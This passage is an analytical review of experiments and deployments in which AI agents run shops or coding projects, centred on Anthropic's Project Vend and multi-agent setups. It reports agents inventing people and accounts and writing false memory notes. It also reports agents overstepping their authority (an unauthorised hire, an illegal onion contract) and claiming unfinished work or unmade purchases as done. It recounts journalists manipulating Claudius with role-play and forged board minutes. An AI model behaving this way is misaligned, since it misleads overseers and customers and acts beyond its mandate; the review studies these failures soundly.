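The agents made more money under Hermes, but they weren't more steadily active. The Sustained Window Rate, averaged over the eight models, was 43% under ReAct and 39% under Hermes. With Hermes, the rate rose for five models and fell for three. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 99.4% to 66.1%, while its final assets rose from 40,890 to 52,930 yuan. Hermes seems to have helped the agents run better shops without making them more persistent.

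Persistence alone isn't worth much, either. A simple program that checked the shop daily and replaced products that weren't selling scored 100% on persistence, but it made less money than Qwen3.7-Max under Hermes, which scored only 22.2% yet had the best result of any agent.

We also can't tell which part of Hermes produced the gain. Claude Opus 4.8 made 261 calls to the memory tool over its three Hermes runs, wrote no skills, and gained 11.5%, the least of the seven models that improved. Kimi K2.6 wrote a skill in every run and was the only model that did worse with Hermes. The ReAct agents also had a memory document, so the comparison can't show how much better agents do with memory than without it.

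Notes sometimes made things worse. In one Hermes run, Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, but each product had its own demand. The belief persisted in its memory, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

### More notes, but mixed results

Other simulations from 2026 don't show as clear a link between taking notes and lasting longer as YC-Bench does. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online stores for a year, five times each. When the history reaches 120,000 tokens, the program deletes roughly the oldest half. The agent knows this in advance and can save up to 20 notes.

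GPT-5.5 used its notes most, with 135 memory calls per run, yet it went bankrupt twice in five runs. Both bankruptcies came on day 17, before the agent had received any money from sales, so remembering past trading could hardly have prevented them. Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote a note and went bankrupt four times, but it was also the weakest model on several measures that have little to do with memory, so its bankruptcies may not be due to the lack of notes.

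Forgetting may have hurt agents more on price than on survival. When agents rebought an item from an honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models overpaid, relative to their best earlier price, by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The program may have deleted the earlier price, the agent may have failed to write it down, or the agent may have had it and not learned from it. Fan and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these causes.

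A memory tool matters less for other kinds of forgetting, when the agent can just look the fact up again. About a third of the agents' catalogue and supplier searches repeated one from earlier in the same run, but the repeats took up only 83 minutes of a simulated working year of 219,000 minutes.

Memory tools don't guarantee survival. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes and a memory tool to run a supermarket for 180 days, and reported each model's best run. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 reached the end. Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four lasted between 58 and 73. The store starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so it could stay open for 50 days if the agent did nothing. Even in their best runs, the four shortest-lived models lasted only 8 to 23 days longer than that.

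Newer models have been tested on how well they run a business, which is different from whether they break down. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a network of 20 vending machines over 180 days. The agents had a notebook that survived compaction, but four of the five still did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock.

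### A missing experiment

The table shows what these researchers changed and what they left alone.

| Simulation | Memory available to the agents | What varied between the reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Notes and reminders | Model |
| YC-Bench | Scratchpad shown at every turn | Model and, in a separate test, length of history |
| MerchantBench | Memory document, or Hermes's memory and skills | Model and whole scaffold |
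| E-Commerce Bench | Up to 20 notes | Model |
| RetailBench | Notes and a memory tool | Model and scaffold, but only each model's best run |
| AutoVend | Notebook | Model |

MerchantBench changes memory and many other things at once, and YC-Bench changes the visible history but not the notes. The other studies only observe how agents use the memory they have. *AgenticSTS* (2026) does switch memory and skills on and off, but it uses the card game Slay the Spire rather than a business simulation.

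The missing experiment would cost about $305 in YC-Bench, which is open source. That would pay for twenty GLM-5 runs with the scratchpad and twenty without, at the average cost of $7.62 per run. GLM-5 never went bankrupt in its three runs with the scratchpad, so frequent bankruptcies without it would be strong evidence that the notes matter.

A second test could give a weak model the notes that Opus wrote in the same simulated world. If the weak model avoided the adversarial clients, its problem had been deciding what to write down. If it accepted their tasks anyway, as Sonnet did despite its own rules, better notes wouldn't have fixed the problem.

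## What did customer records, cost data and fixed procedures change in Anthropic's shop?

Anthropic's office shop lost money in the spring of 2025 but made a steady weekly profit by that autumn. Between those periods, Anthropic gave the agent customer records, cost data and a procedure to follow before quoting a price. The evidence is strongest for the procedure, because Anthropic saw quotes become more realistic once the agent had to check them. But Anthropic also replaced the model twice during those months, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from the scaffold.

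### A month of trading with notes

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* covers phase one, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, and Backlund told Latent Space that the code was almost the same as in the first Vending-Bench, with real sales instead of simulated ones. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and played the part of wholesalers.

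Claudius also had tools for keeping notes, for example on its current balance and projected cash flow.

The shop lost money anyway. Its net worth fell most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without research, bought a lot of them, and priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Staff also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube.

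Better notes would have prevented only some of this. Claudius never looked up the market price of the cubes, so it had no price to record. A note of the correct payment account could have stopped it from making one up. The discounts are harder to classify. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, so a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but offered them again within days. The decision may have dropped out of its context window, or Claudius may have still had it in context and given in to the next customer who asked.

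On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

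Claudius's notes then described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to work. The false note didn't cause the confusion, which had already begun, and may even have helped end it. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

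Claudius lost coherence for about a day but recovered, so this wasn't a breakdown. The shop kept trading throughout phase one, though badly. Project Vend is therefore evidence of how well an agent makes decisions over several months, but it provides very little evidence of how long an agent can run before breaking down.

### The changes, one by one

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December and covers phase two. Anthropic added several tools and a procedure, along with a manager agent and a merchandise agent. The table lists each tool and the procedure with the phase-one failure it could have prevented.

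| Change | Failure it targets | Reported evidence that the failure fell |
|---|---|---|
| Customer relationship management (CRM) system | Poor tracking of dealings with customers | None specific to the CRM |
| Purchase cost always visible | Selling stock below cost | Fewer loss-making weeks, though branded hats still sold very cheaply |
| Web browser and deeper research | Quoting without research | More realistic prices and delivery times, together with the required check |
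| Payment links | Customers who don't pay, and possibly the invented account | None |
| Reminders | Tasks left undone | None |
| Required check of price and delivery time | Low prices and over-optimistic delivery dates | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |

A CRM system keeps a record for each customer, supplier, order and delivery. Anthropic had proposed one in June, when it listed learning and memory among the main difficulties of phase one. Unlike a scratchpad, a CRM gives the agent an obvious place to look when a customer asks about an order. Anthropic doesn't report how many orders were lost or duplicated before and after the change, so we can't tell whether the CRM helped. Its profit chart shows when Claudius got the CRM, but profits depend on much more than remembering orders.

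Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in its inventory. Like the YC-Bench scratchpad, which stayed in the prompt at every turn, the cost display requires no retrieval. It should help with stock the shop already owns, such as cubes on a shelf. It can't help with special orders for items the shop has never bought, because they have no purchase cost yet, so the agent needs to do research for those.

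An agent that can see its costs can still choose a bad price. Anthropic says the shop sold hats with its own brand name very cheaply, and the company isn't entirely sure why. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop lost 50% on each hat.

Payment links let Claudius collect the money before it placed an order. They could also have prevented the Venmo mistake, since an agent that sends a generated link doesn't have to supply the account details itself. Neither report gives a count of unpaid orders, and although no other invented account appears in the December report, that doesn't show there were none.

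A reminder to check the storeroom again in the afternoon might have kept some of the first Vending-Bench runs from failing, because the agent would have seen it without looking for it. Anthropic mentions reminders only in a list of minor improvements and gives no results for them.

Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times had the clearest effect. In phase one, it answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, which Anthropic considers more realistic. The company ranks procedures among its most effective changes.

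This is better evidence than the profits, because the behaviour that changed was the one the procedure targeted. Numbers would make it stronger, such as the share of quotes below cost before and after. Anthropic says the better research tools also helped a lot, and their effect can't be separated from the procedure's. Each may well have depended on the other, since an agent might not use its browser unless told to check prices, and it needs somewhere to check them.

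Anthropic compares procedures to institutional memory. A procedure applies when a particular event occurs, such as a customer asking for a product, whereas the agent has to remember to consult ordinary notes.

Anthropic describes this as "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it only put the requirement in the prompt. The limit on purchases was much firmer, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface and couldn't buy anything without a human. Some of the shop's better results may therefore be due to people stopping bad purchases, and Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened.

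The Latent Space interview describes another change that the December report leaves out. In phase one, a single agent jumped between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. Andon Labs split it into parallel branches, each of which handled its own conversation and shared only some memory with the others. The split could have reduced mix-ups between orders as much as the CRM did, since each context window held less unrelated text, but no one measured that effect.

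### From losses to steady profits

Anthropic says that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as phase two progressed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. The business did improve, but the agent improved less than the chart suggests.

The chart combines all the shop's locations. During phase two, Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Combining machines makes loss-making weeks rarer even if the agent gets no better. Suppose each machine makes an average of $50 a week, with a standard deviation of $100, and the results are independent and normally distributed. One machine would lose money in 31% of weeks. Four together would average $200 a week with a standard deviation of $200, so they would lose money in 16% of weeks.

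The starting point was also unusually bad. The phase-one net worth chart in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, and one purchase of metal cubes caused its steepest fall. Without another craze like the one for cubes, the following months would probably have looked better anyway. Some of the cubes did become profitable in phase two, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay someone else to engrave them.

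Anthropic also doesn't say whether the profits include the cost of running the models. A CRM, a browser and more research all add to the text the models process for each sale, so a shop could improve its margin on snacks while its total costs went up.

### The model changed as well

In phase two, the shop ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. The heavy losses ended around the time Anthropic released Sonnet 4.0 in late May 2025, and the unbroken run of profits began just after it released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The company doesn't say exactly when the shop switched, and it could have used either model before release. Still, the timing is consistent with the models causing most of the improvement.

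Later experience supports part of that explanation. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that the shop was running the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius had become better at not quoting too low a price. The cost display and the required check had targeted the same fault, which a better model evidently also reduces, though Backlund gives no figures.

Anthropic also rewrote the prompts, which it says reduced unwise discounts. But the staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen because the agent refused more often or because fewer people asked. Anthropic doesn't report the number of requests, which would distinguish between these explanations.

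Anthropic and Andon Labs also kept changing the scaffold, so there was no clear boundary between the phases. By June 2025, Anthropic was already saying that better tools had made Claudius more reliable since phase one.

Anthropic's report doesn't support the heading The Decoder gave its account of the phase-two scaffold, "Structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence". In the report, Anthropic judges procedures more useful than the manager agent but never compares them with the new models. The company could have made that comparison once it had four machines, by running one on Sonnet 4.5 with the phase-one scaffold. Because each location had different customers, it would also have needed to swap the scaffolds between machines after a few weeks.

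### What the records and checks missed

Claudius continued to make serious mistakes in phase two, mostly in situations that its new tools didn't cover.

A product engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on the price of a large quantity of onions that the engineer would buy in January. Claudius and its manager agent both supported the idea, and the manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The agents had looked up suppliers and price ranges, much as a pricing procedure would require, but nothing had prompted them to check whether the deal was legal.

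When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It backed down only when someone else pointed out these problems.

The third case arose when Claudius held a vote on a name for its new manager. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted this and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. Petersson told Latent Space that another participant had gained 164,000 votes for his own suggestion by convincing Claudius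 that every Apple employee backed it.

These failures differ from the forgotten orders and false beliefs about stock that memory tools are meant to prevent. The onion contract and the job offer came from ignorance of the law and of the limits of Claudius's authority. The vote came mostly from gullibility. Claudius believed people who had a reason to mislead it, which an agent can do even with a perfect memory of its goal and orders.

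One way to tell gullibility from a loss of coherence is to check whether the agent's actions contradicted its own records. Claudius contradicted its earlier decision when it resumed discounts days after deciding to stop them, so a reminder might have helped. But it had no record contradicting the person who claimed to speak for a whole department, and a CRM might even have made things worse by storing that claim as a fact. A voting tool that allowed only one vote per person would have prevented the inflated totals without requiring Claudius to judge anyone's honesty.

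In the election, Claudius set out to choose a name but ended up appointing a person. It had lost track of its task and believed a false claim, so the election also shows how one of these problems can lead to the other.

### Both setups in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the three-week test in an article republished by To Vima.

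In the phase-one setup, Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it, but not after nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Over more than 140 messages, Katherine Long, a reporter, persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague, Rob Barry, then cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt.

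After a week, Anthropic switched to the phase-two setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager agent. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents eventually accepted this, and everything was free again.

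The newer setup may have held out longer, but the test doesn't show why, because the model and the scaffold changed together. The journalists had also had a week of practice, which made the second setup's task harder. The phase-two additions and a better model weren't enough to protect the shop from determined customers.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up, which made it easier for it to lose track of goals and rules. If so, this was partly a failure of coherence. That explanation fits the Soviet vending machine episode fairly well, because Claudius resisted for more than a hundred messages before it gave in. It is less convincing for the forged minutes, because they could fool an agent even with an empty context window.

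To test whether a full context window led Claudius to give the stock away, Anthropic could show the same minutes to twenty fresh copies of the agent and twenty copies with weeks of newsroom history. If both groups gave the stock away equally often, the full window would not be the cause. Better notes would then have helped little, and Claudius would have needed a way to verify who could change its instructions.

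### The real shops of 2026

Anthropic's own shop seems to have kept improving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson said the shop was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. Petersson was describing his own company's product, and no human ran a comparable shop.

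Lichtenberg also describes a trial with almost the opposite results to The Wall Street Journal's. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. Vendo rejected the letter, but it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived only just in time.

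Vendo was less gullible than Claudius, at least on this occasion, but it failed at the record-keeping a CRM is supposed to support. Petersson attributed this to the number of simultaneous requests. A tool could have prevented the false entries by refusing to mark an item as bought without a receipt number.

In April 2026, Andon Labs also opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 to spend. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing The New York Times, adds that Luna kept ordering candles and that its scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna ran on a better model than any in Project Vend's first two phases, but it still had trouble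 with orders and schedules in a more complicated business.

Neither Andon Market nor the company's café in Stockholm had made a profit by the latest reports. The café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the agent costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. These losses aren't good evidence of incoherence, because even a perfectly coherent manager might lose money at Andon Market. The store pays $7,500 a month in rent, or about $250 a day before wages and stock, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), while Anthropic gave Claudius space in its office.

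None of these accounts compares a shop before and after a change to its scaffold. In the closest case, Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and had it in memory, but lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising coverage by The Decoder, says the policy called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal if they continued. Luna had logged only six of the 17 late arrivals.

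Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A procedure that made Luna open the policy each time it logged a late arrival could have led it to the policy much earlier, though it would have missed the eleven late arrivals that Luna never logged.

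This is a single case, and Andon Labs both reminded Luna and hinted at the answer by asking whether the employee was still a good fit. A fairer test would have told Luna only to check whether any of its rules applied that week.

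## Does adding a manager or a specialist agent help?

A second agent helps most when it takes over a separate part of the work or checks something the first agent can't. The manager agent in Anthropic's shop did neither very well. Discounts fell after it was added, but refunds and store credits rose. A merchandise agent with its own job seems to have done better. Controlled experiments with other agents fit this pattern, but most use tasks far too short to show whether a second agent delays breakdown.

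### A boss for Claudius

In phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius to put more pressure on it to perform and to curb its discounts and free items. Cash used a tool to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel for the two agents, and Cash told it that all financial decisions needed approval.

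Cash was an enthusiastic but careless manager. In one message it congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue, about twice the target, and banned prices with a margin below 50%. It also miscalculated by $63.55 how far the shop was from its $15,000 goal for the quarter. The ban on low margins doesn't seem to have been very effective, given the loss on the branded hats.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently. It approved about eight times as many, so it refused roughly one in nine.

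This is the clearest case of displacement in Project Vend because Anthropic reported on four kinds of generosity, including two that Cash wasn't brought in to reduce. If it had reported only discounts and free items, Cash would have looked like a success.

### Did the manager save any money?

We can't tell, because Anthropic doesn't give the dollar value of any of the four categories. The shop loses the whole price when it gives a refund, but only part of it when it gives a discount. On a $20 item, one refund costs as much revenue as five 20% discounts.

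Let D, G, R and C be the monthly losses from discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before Cash arrived. If the average size of each stayed the same, the monthly loss changed by

2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5G

Cash could have either saved or lost the shop money overall, and both would fit everything Anthropic reports. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the shop had been losing $500 a month on discounts, $200 on free items, $150 on refunds and $100 on credits, Cash would have saved $500 and cost $400, a gain of $100 a month. If refunds had started at $250 instead, Cash would have cost $600, a loss of $100 a month.

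The counts are also hard to interpret. The shop opened new locations during phase two, so refunds would probably have risen with sales anyway, and some were presumably owed because an order had gone wrong. The new prompts and the staff's fading interest might have reduced discounts even without Cash. The approval rate is ambiguous too, because Claudius may have stopped passing on requests that Cash was likely to refuse, leaving mostly reasonable ones.

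Anthropic concluded that the manager, Cash, "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance", and that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

### Nights of "eternal transcendence"

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "eternal transcendence infinite complete" and celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius agreed with all of it and listed 27 notes about the journey among the night's achievements. If those notes existed, keeping them did not get either agent back to work.

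The second agent made this failure possible. A lone shopkeeper has little to respond to at night, when no customers are writing, but Cash's messages kept prompting replies from Claudius, which Cash then praised. Lone agents can also get stuck, as the first Vending-Bench showed, but there the program's automatic reminders kept the agent talking.

Anthropic compares these nights to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its Claude 4 system card. More forceful prompting eventually stopped the episodes. The agents lost track of their goal for hours at a time, but the shop kept trading, so this wasn't a breakdown.

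### The same model makes the same mistakes

Anthropic says Cash showed poor judgement because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. For instance, both agents favoured the illegal onion contract.

A manager's value depends on how often it catches the worker's mistakes, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. Suppose 10% of the deals Claudius proposes are bad. If Cash, the manager, misses a tenth of those, only 1% of all proposals are bad deals that get through. If Cash misses nine-tenths because it makes the same errors as Claudius, 9% are, so adding the manager barely helps.

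Some evidence suggests that copies of a model think alike. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that as more agents worked on a problem, their reasoning became more similar, so each extra agent contributed less that was new. In groups with more varied agents, the reasoning overlapped less and the results were better.

However, checking by the same model can still help. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models are typically better at picking the best of several answers than at producing a good one. A manager running on the same model as Claudius might therefore improve on it by comparing three possible responses to a customer. But this would help less if the model's preferences were the problem. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's troubles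 came from training the models to be helpful, which made them treat customers like friends. A manager with the same training will tend to choose the generous option too.

Managers can also make good decisions worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a condition for when agents improve by reading one another's answers, and the same arithmetic applies to a manager. Let p be the share of decisions that are right before the review, f the chance that the review fixes a wrong one, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The review changes the share of right decisions by

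(1 − p)f − pb

which is positive only if p is below f/(f + b). A manager that fixes 30% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones helps any worker that is right less than about 86% of the time. A worker that is right 70% of the time gains 5.5 percentage points, but one that is right 95% of the time loses more than three. So a manager that was worth having can become a burden when the worker gets a better model.

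### Clothius, the specialist

Anthropic also added Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks. It had its own tools, such as one for placing an image on a product. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, and The Decoder says the ball had a profit margin above 40%. Anthropic considers Clothius more successful than Cash, partly because the roles were clearly separate and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

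This is a plausible judgement, but it wasn't measured. Merchandise was popular with staff, so it might have sold just as well if Claudius had been given the design tools. It was also easier for Clothius to look successful, because it brought in new sales, whereas Cash had to restrain an agent that tended to please people. Anthropic could have tested whether separating the jobs mattered by giving one agent both jobs and all the tools for a few weeks, then comparing the number of mistaken orders.

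### Controlled comparisons of agent groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using nine models. In a managed group, a lead agent divides up the task and checks the results. In an independent group, the agents work separately and the program joins their answers without comparing them. Every arrangement had the same tools and total budget.

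The changes in the table are relative to the success rate of one agent.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Managed group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

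Financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the manager combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't split this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The managed group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

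A discount request is more like the diorite wall, because it is one small decision and Claudius already has most of the facts. Designing and ordering merchandise is closer to the financial analysis, because Clothius can do it without knowing how many cans of cola are left.

Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread, using the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. By this measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold in managed ones, compared with a single agent. But groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, the error measure had no significant effect on performance.

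The same study measured how often agents failed to use facts they had already established, which bears directly on coherence. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for managed groups. Managed groups also had a new kind of failure, in which agents misread messages or got conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8%. Adding a manager therefore displaced some failures, but on a small enough scale that the trade looks worthwhile. In groups where the agents also talked to one another directly, the new failures reached 12.4%.

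Kim and colleagues conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The table partly supports this. Managers helped on none of the three task sets above that level, but they clearly helped on only one of the three below it. The statistics are also weaker than the paper suggests. The finding that gains shrink as the single agent improves doesn't hold under the paper's strictest checks. The one that does is that groups do better on tasks that single agents also do well, which is unsurprising. Still, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a single agent with a planner and an executor that used the same model and tools. The pair modestly helped weaker models, at a higher cost.

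The main limitation is that these tasks were very short. Single agents took about seven turns, with a budget averaging 4,800 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether a manager would keep an agent from drifting over weeks.

### Extra agents or extra computing?

Many other comparisons favour groups because several agents do more computing than one. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examines published results for 14 pairs of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote on five agents' answers before any discussion was right 74.7% of the time. After the five agents debated, they were right only 71.5% of the time. Comparing the debate with a single answer would therefore show a 4.5-point gain, even though the discussion made the group less accurate. These questions each had one correct answer, though, and agents running a shop can't always settle problems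 by voting.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to Cash and Claudius, with an orchestrator directing a single worker. The agents had to work out the tax on 40 invented sales between countries. The orchestrator and its one worker got 72% right, the lowest of four managed arrangements. An orchestrator with five narrow workers got 77%, and the two arrangements in between got 83%. A single agent with no orchestrator came within 6.5 points of the group whose token budget it matched, a gap that could be due to chance.

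When Santos deliberately caused faults that forced the lone worker to start again, the worker's accuracy rose 16 points above its usual level. The second attempt apparently helped a good deal, even without a new agent to check it.

### Cursor's planners, workers and judges

Better evidence about long runs comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how a single agent tried to build a web browser, lost track of what it was doing and kept declaring success. Cursor then had many agents of equal rank choose their own tasks through a shared file. Agents locked the file and failed to release it, so twenty agents did the work of one to three.

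Even with a better way of sharing the file, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole project, according to Lin in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. They worked for long periods without making progress. Cursor solved most of this by giving agents different roles, though it then changed those roles several times. The improvement is good evidence for putting an agent in charge.

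| Role | Job | What Cursor did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Divides the goal into tasks | Merged it into the executor, then brought it back with sub-planners |
| Executor | Leads the workers and sees the plan through | Replaced it with planners after it became overloaded |
| Worker | Completes one task | Kept it |
| Judge | Decides whether another round is needed | Removed it to keep the system simple |
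| Integrator | Checks and merges all the work | Removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it |
| Merge agent | Resolves conflicting edits impartially | Added it later |
| Reviewers | Check the work from different angles | Added them later |

After Cursor removed the separate planner and judge, a single agent, the executor, had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim that unfinished work was complete. Cursor's current planners write no code, and its workers have no information about the larger project.

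Cursor's integrator also moved the problem elsewhere. Cursor added it to control quality and reduce conflicts, but it became a bottleneck. The workers could handle most conflicts themselves, at least at that scale.

We can't credit the roles alone with the improvement, because Cursor also switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to newer OpenAI models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) reports a better comparison, which Cursor ran in July 2026. An old and a new version of the system each tried to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual, with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

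With Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicting edits, and Cursor paused it before the end of its second hour. The new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours and eventually passed every test. This looks like real delay, since the model stayed the same and only the old system spiralled out of control. However, Lin reports only one run of each system, and Cursor had changed many things at once, including the merge agent, the reviewers, shared design documents and the software that tracks edits. Both versions had planners and workers, and Lin doesn't report a graded result for a single agent, so we can't tell from this experiment how much dividing the roles helped.

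Lin thinks the division works mainly because it saves context. A planner's context window doesn't fill up with code, and a worker can use its whole window for one narrow task. *OrchBench* (2026) supports this with simulated projects. Splitting the work raised the quality score by 0.302 when agents had a limit of 16,000 tokens, because a single agent had to compress its history repeatedly. At 128,000 tokens the advantage was only 0.007. If Lin is right, Clothius may have helped by keeping T-shirt orders out of Claudius's context window, while Cash filled it with more messages.

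### When a manager is worth having

Adding a manager has sometimes improved results a lot. Santos cites an Anthropic research system in which a lead agent directed sub-agents. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens. A good planner can also make cheaper worker models usable. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the SQLite project cost $5,153 with Claude Opus 4.8 alone and $1,339 when Opus planned and a cheaper model did the work.

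But the manager is a single point of failure. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analysed failures in four kinds of managed group and attributed only 32.4% of them to the workers and most of the rest to the manager. Managers can also reject good work. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a test on difficult science questions in which at least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time, but the group's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that no manager could have recognised.

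A manager can add information only if it has evidence or a check that the worker lacks. *PACE* includes a proof that agents with the same evidence can't add information about the right answer by talking to one another. They may still do better by thinking for longer, but one agent could do that too. In the shop, the manager's extra evidence or check could be a legal database, a record of everything a customer has already received for free, or a program that calculates the margin.

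Agents with different evidence also have to pass it on and use it properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-choice question among several agents, their debate produced fewer right answers than guessing would have. Passing information along can also spread mistakes. In Santos's experiment, one false record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every arrangement, with the largest drop in the most finely divided groups.

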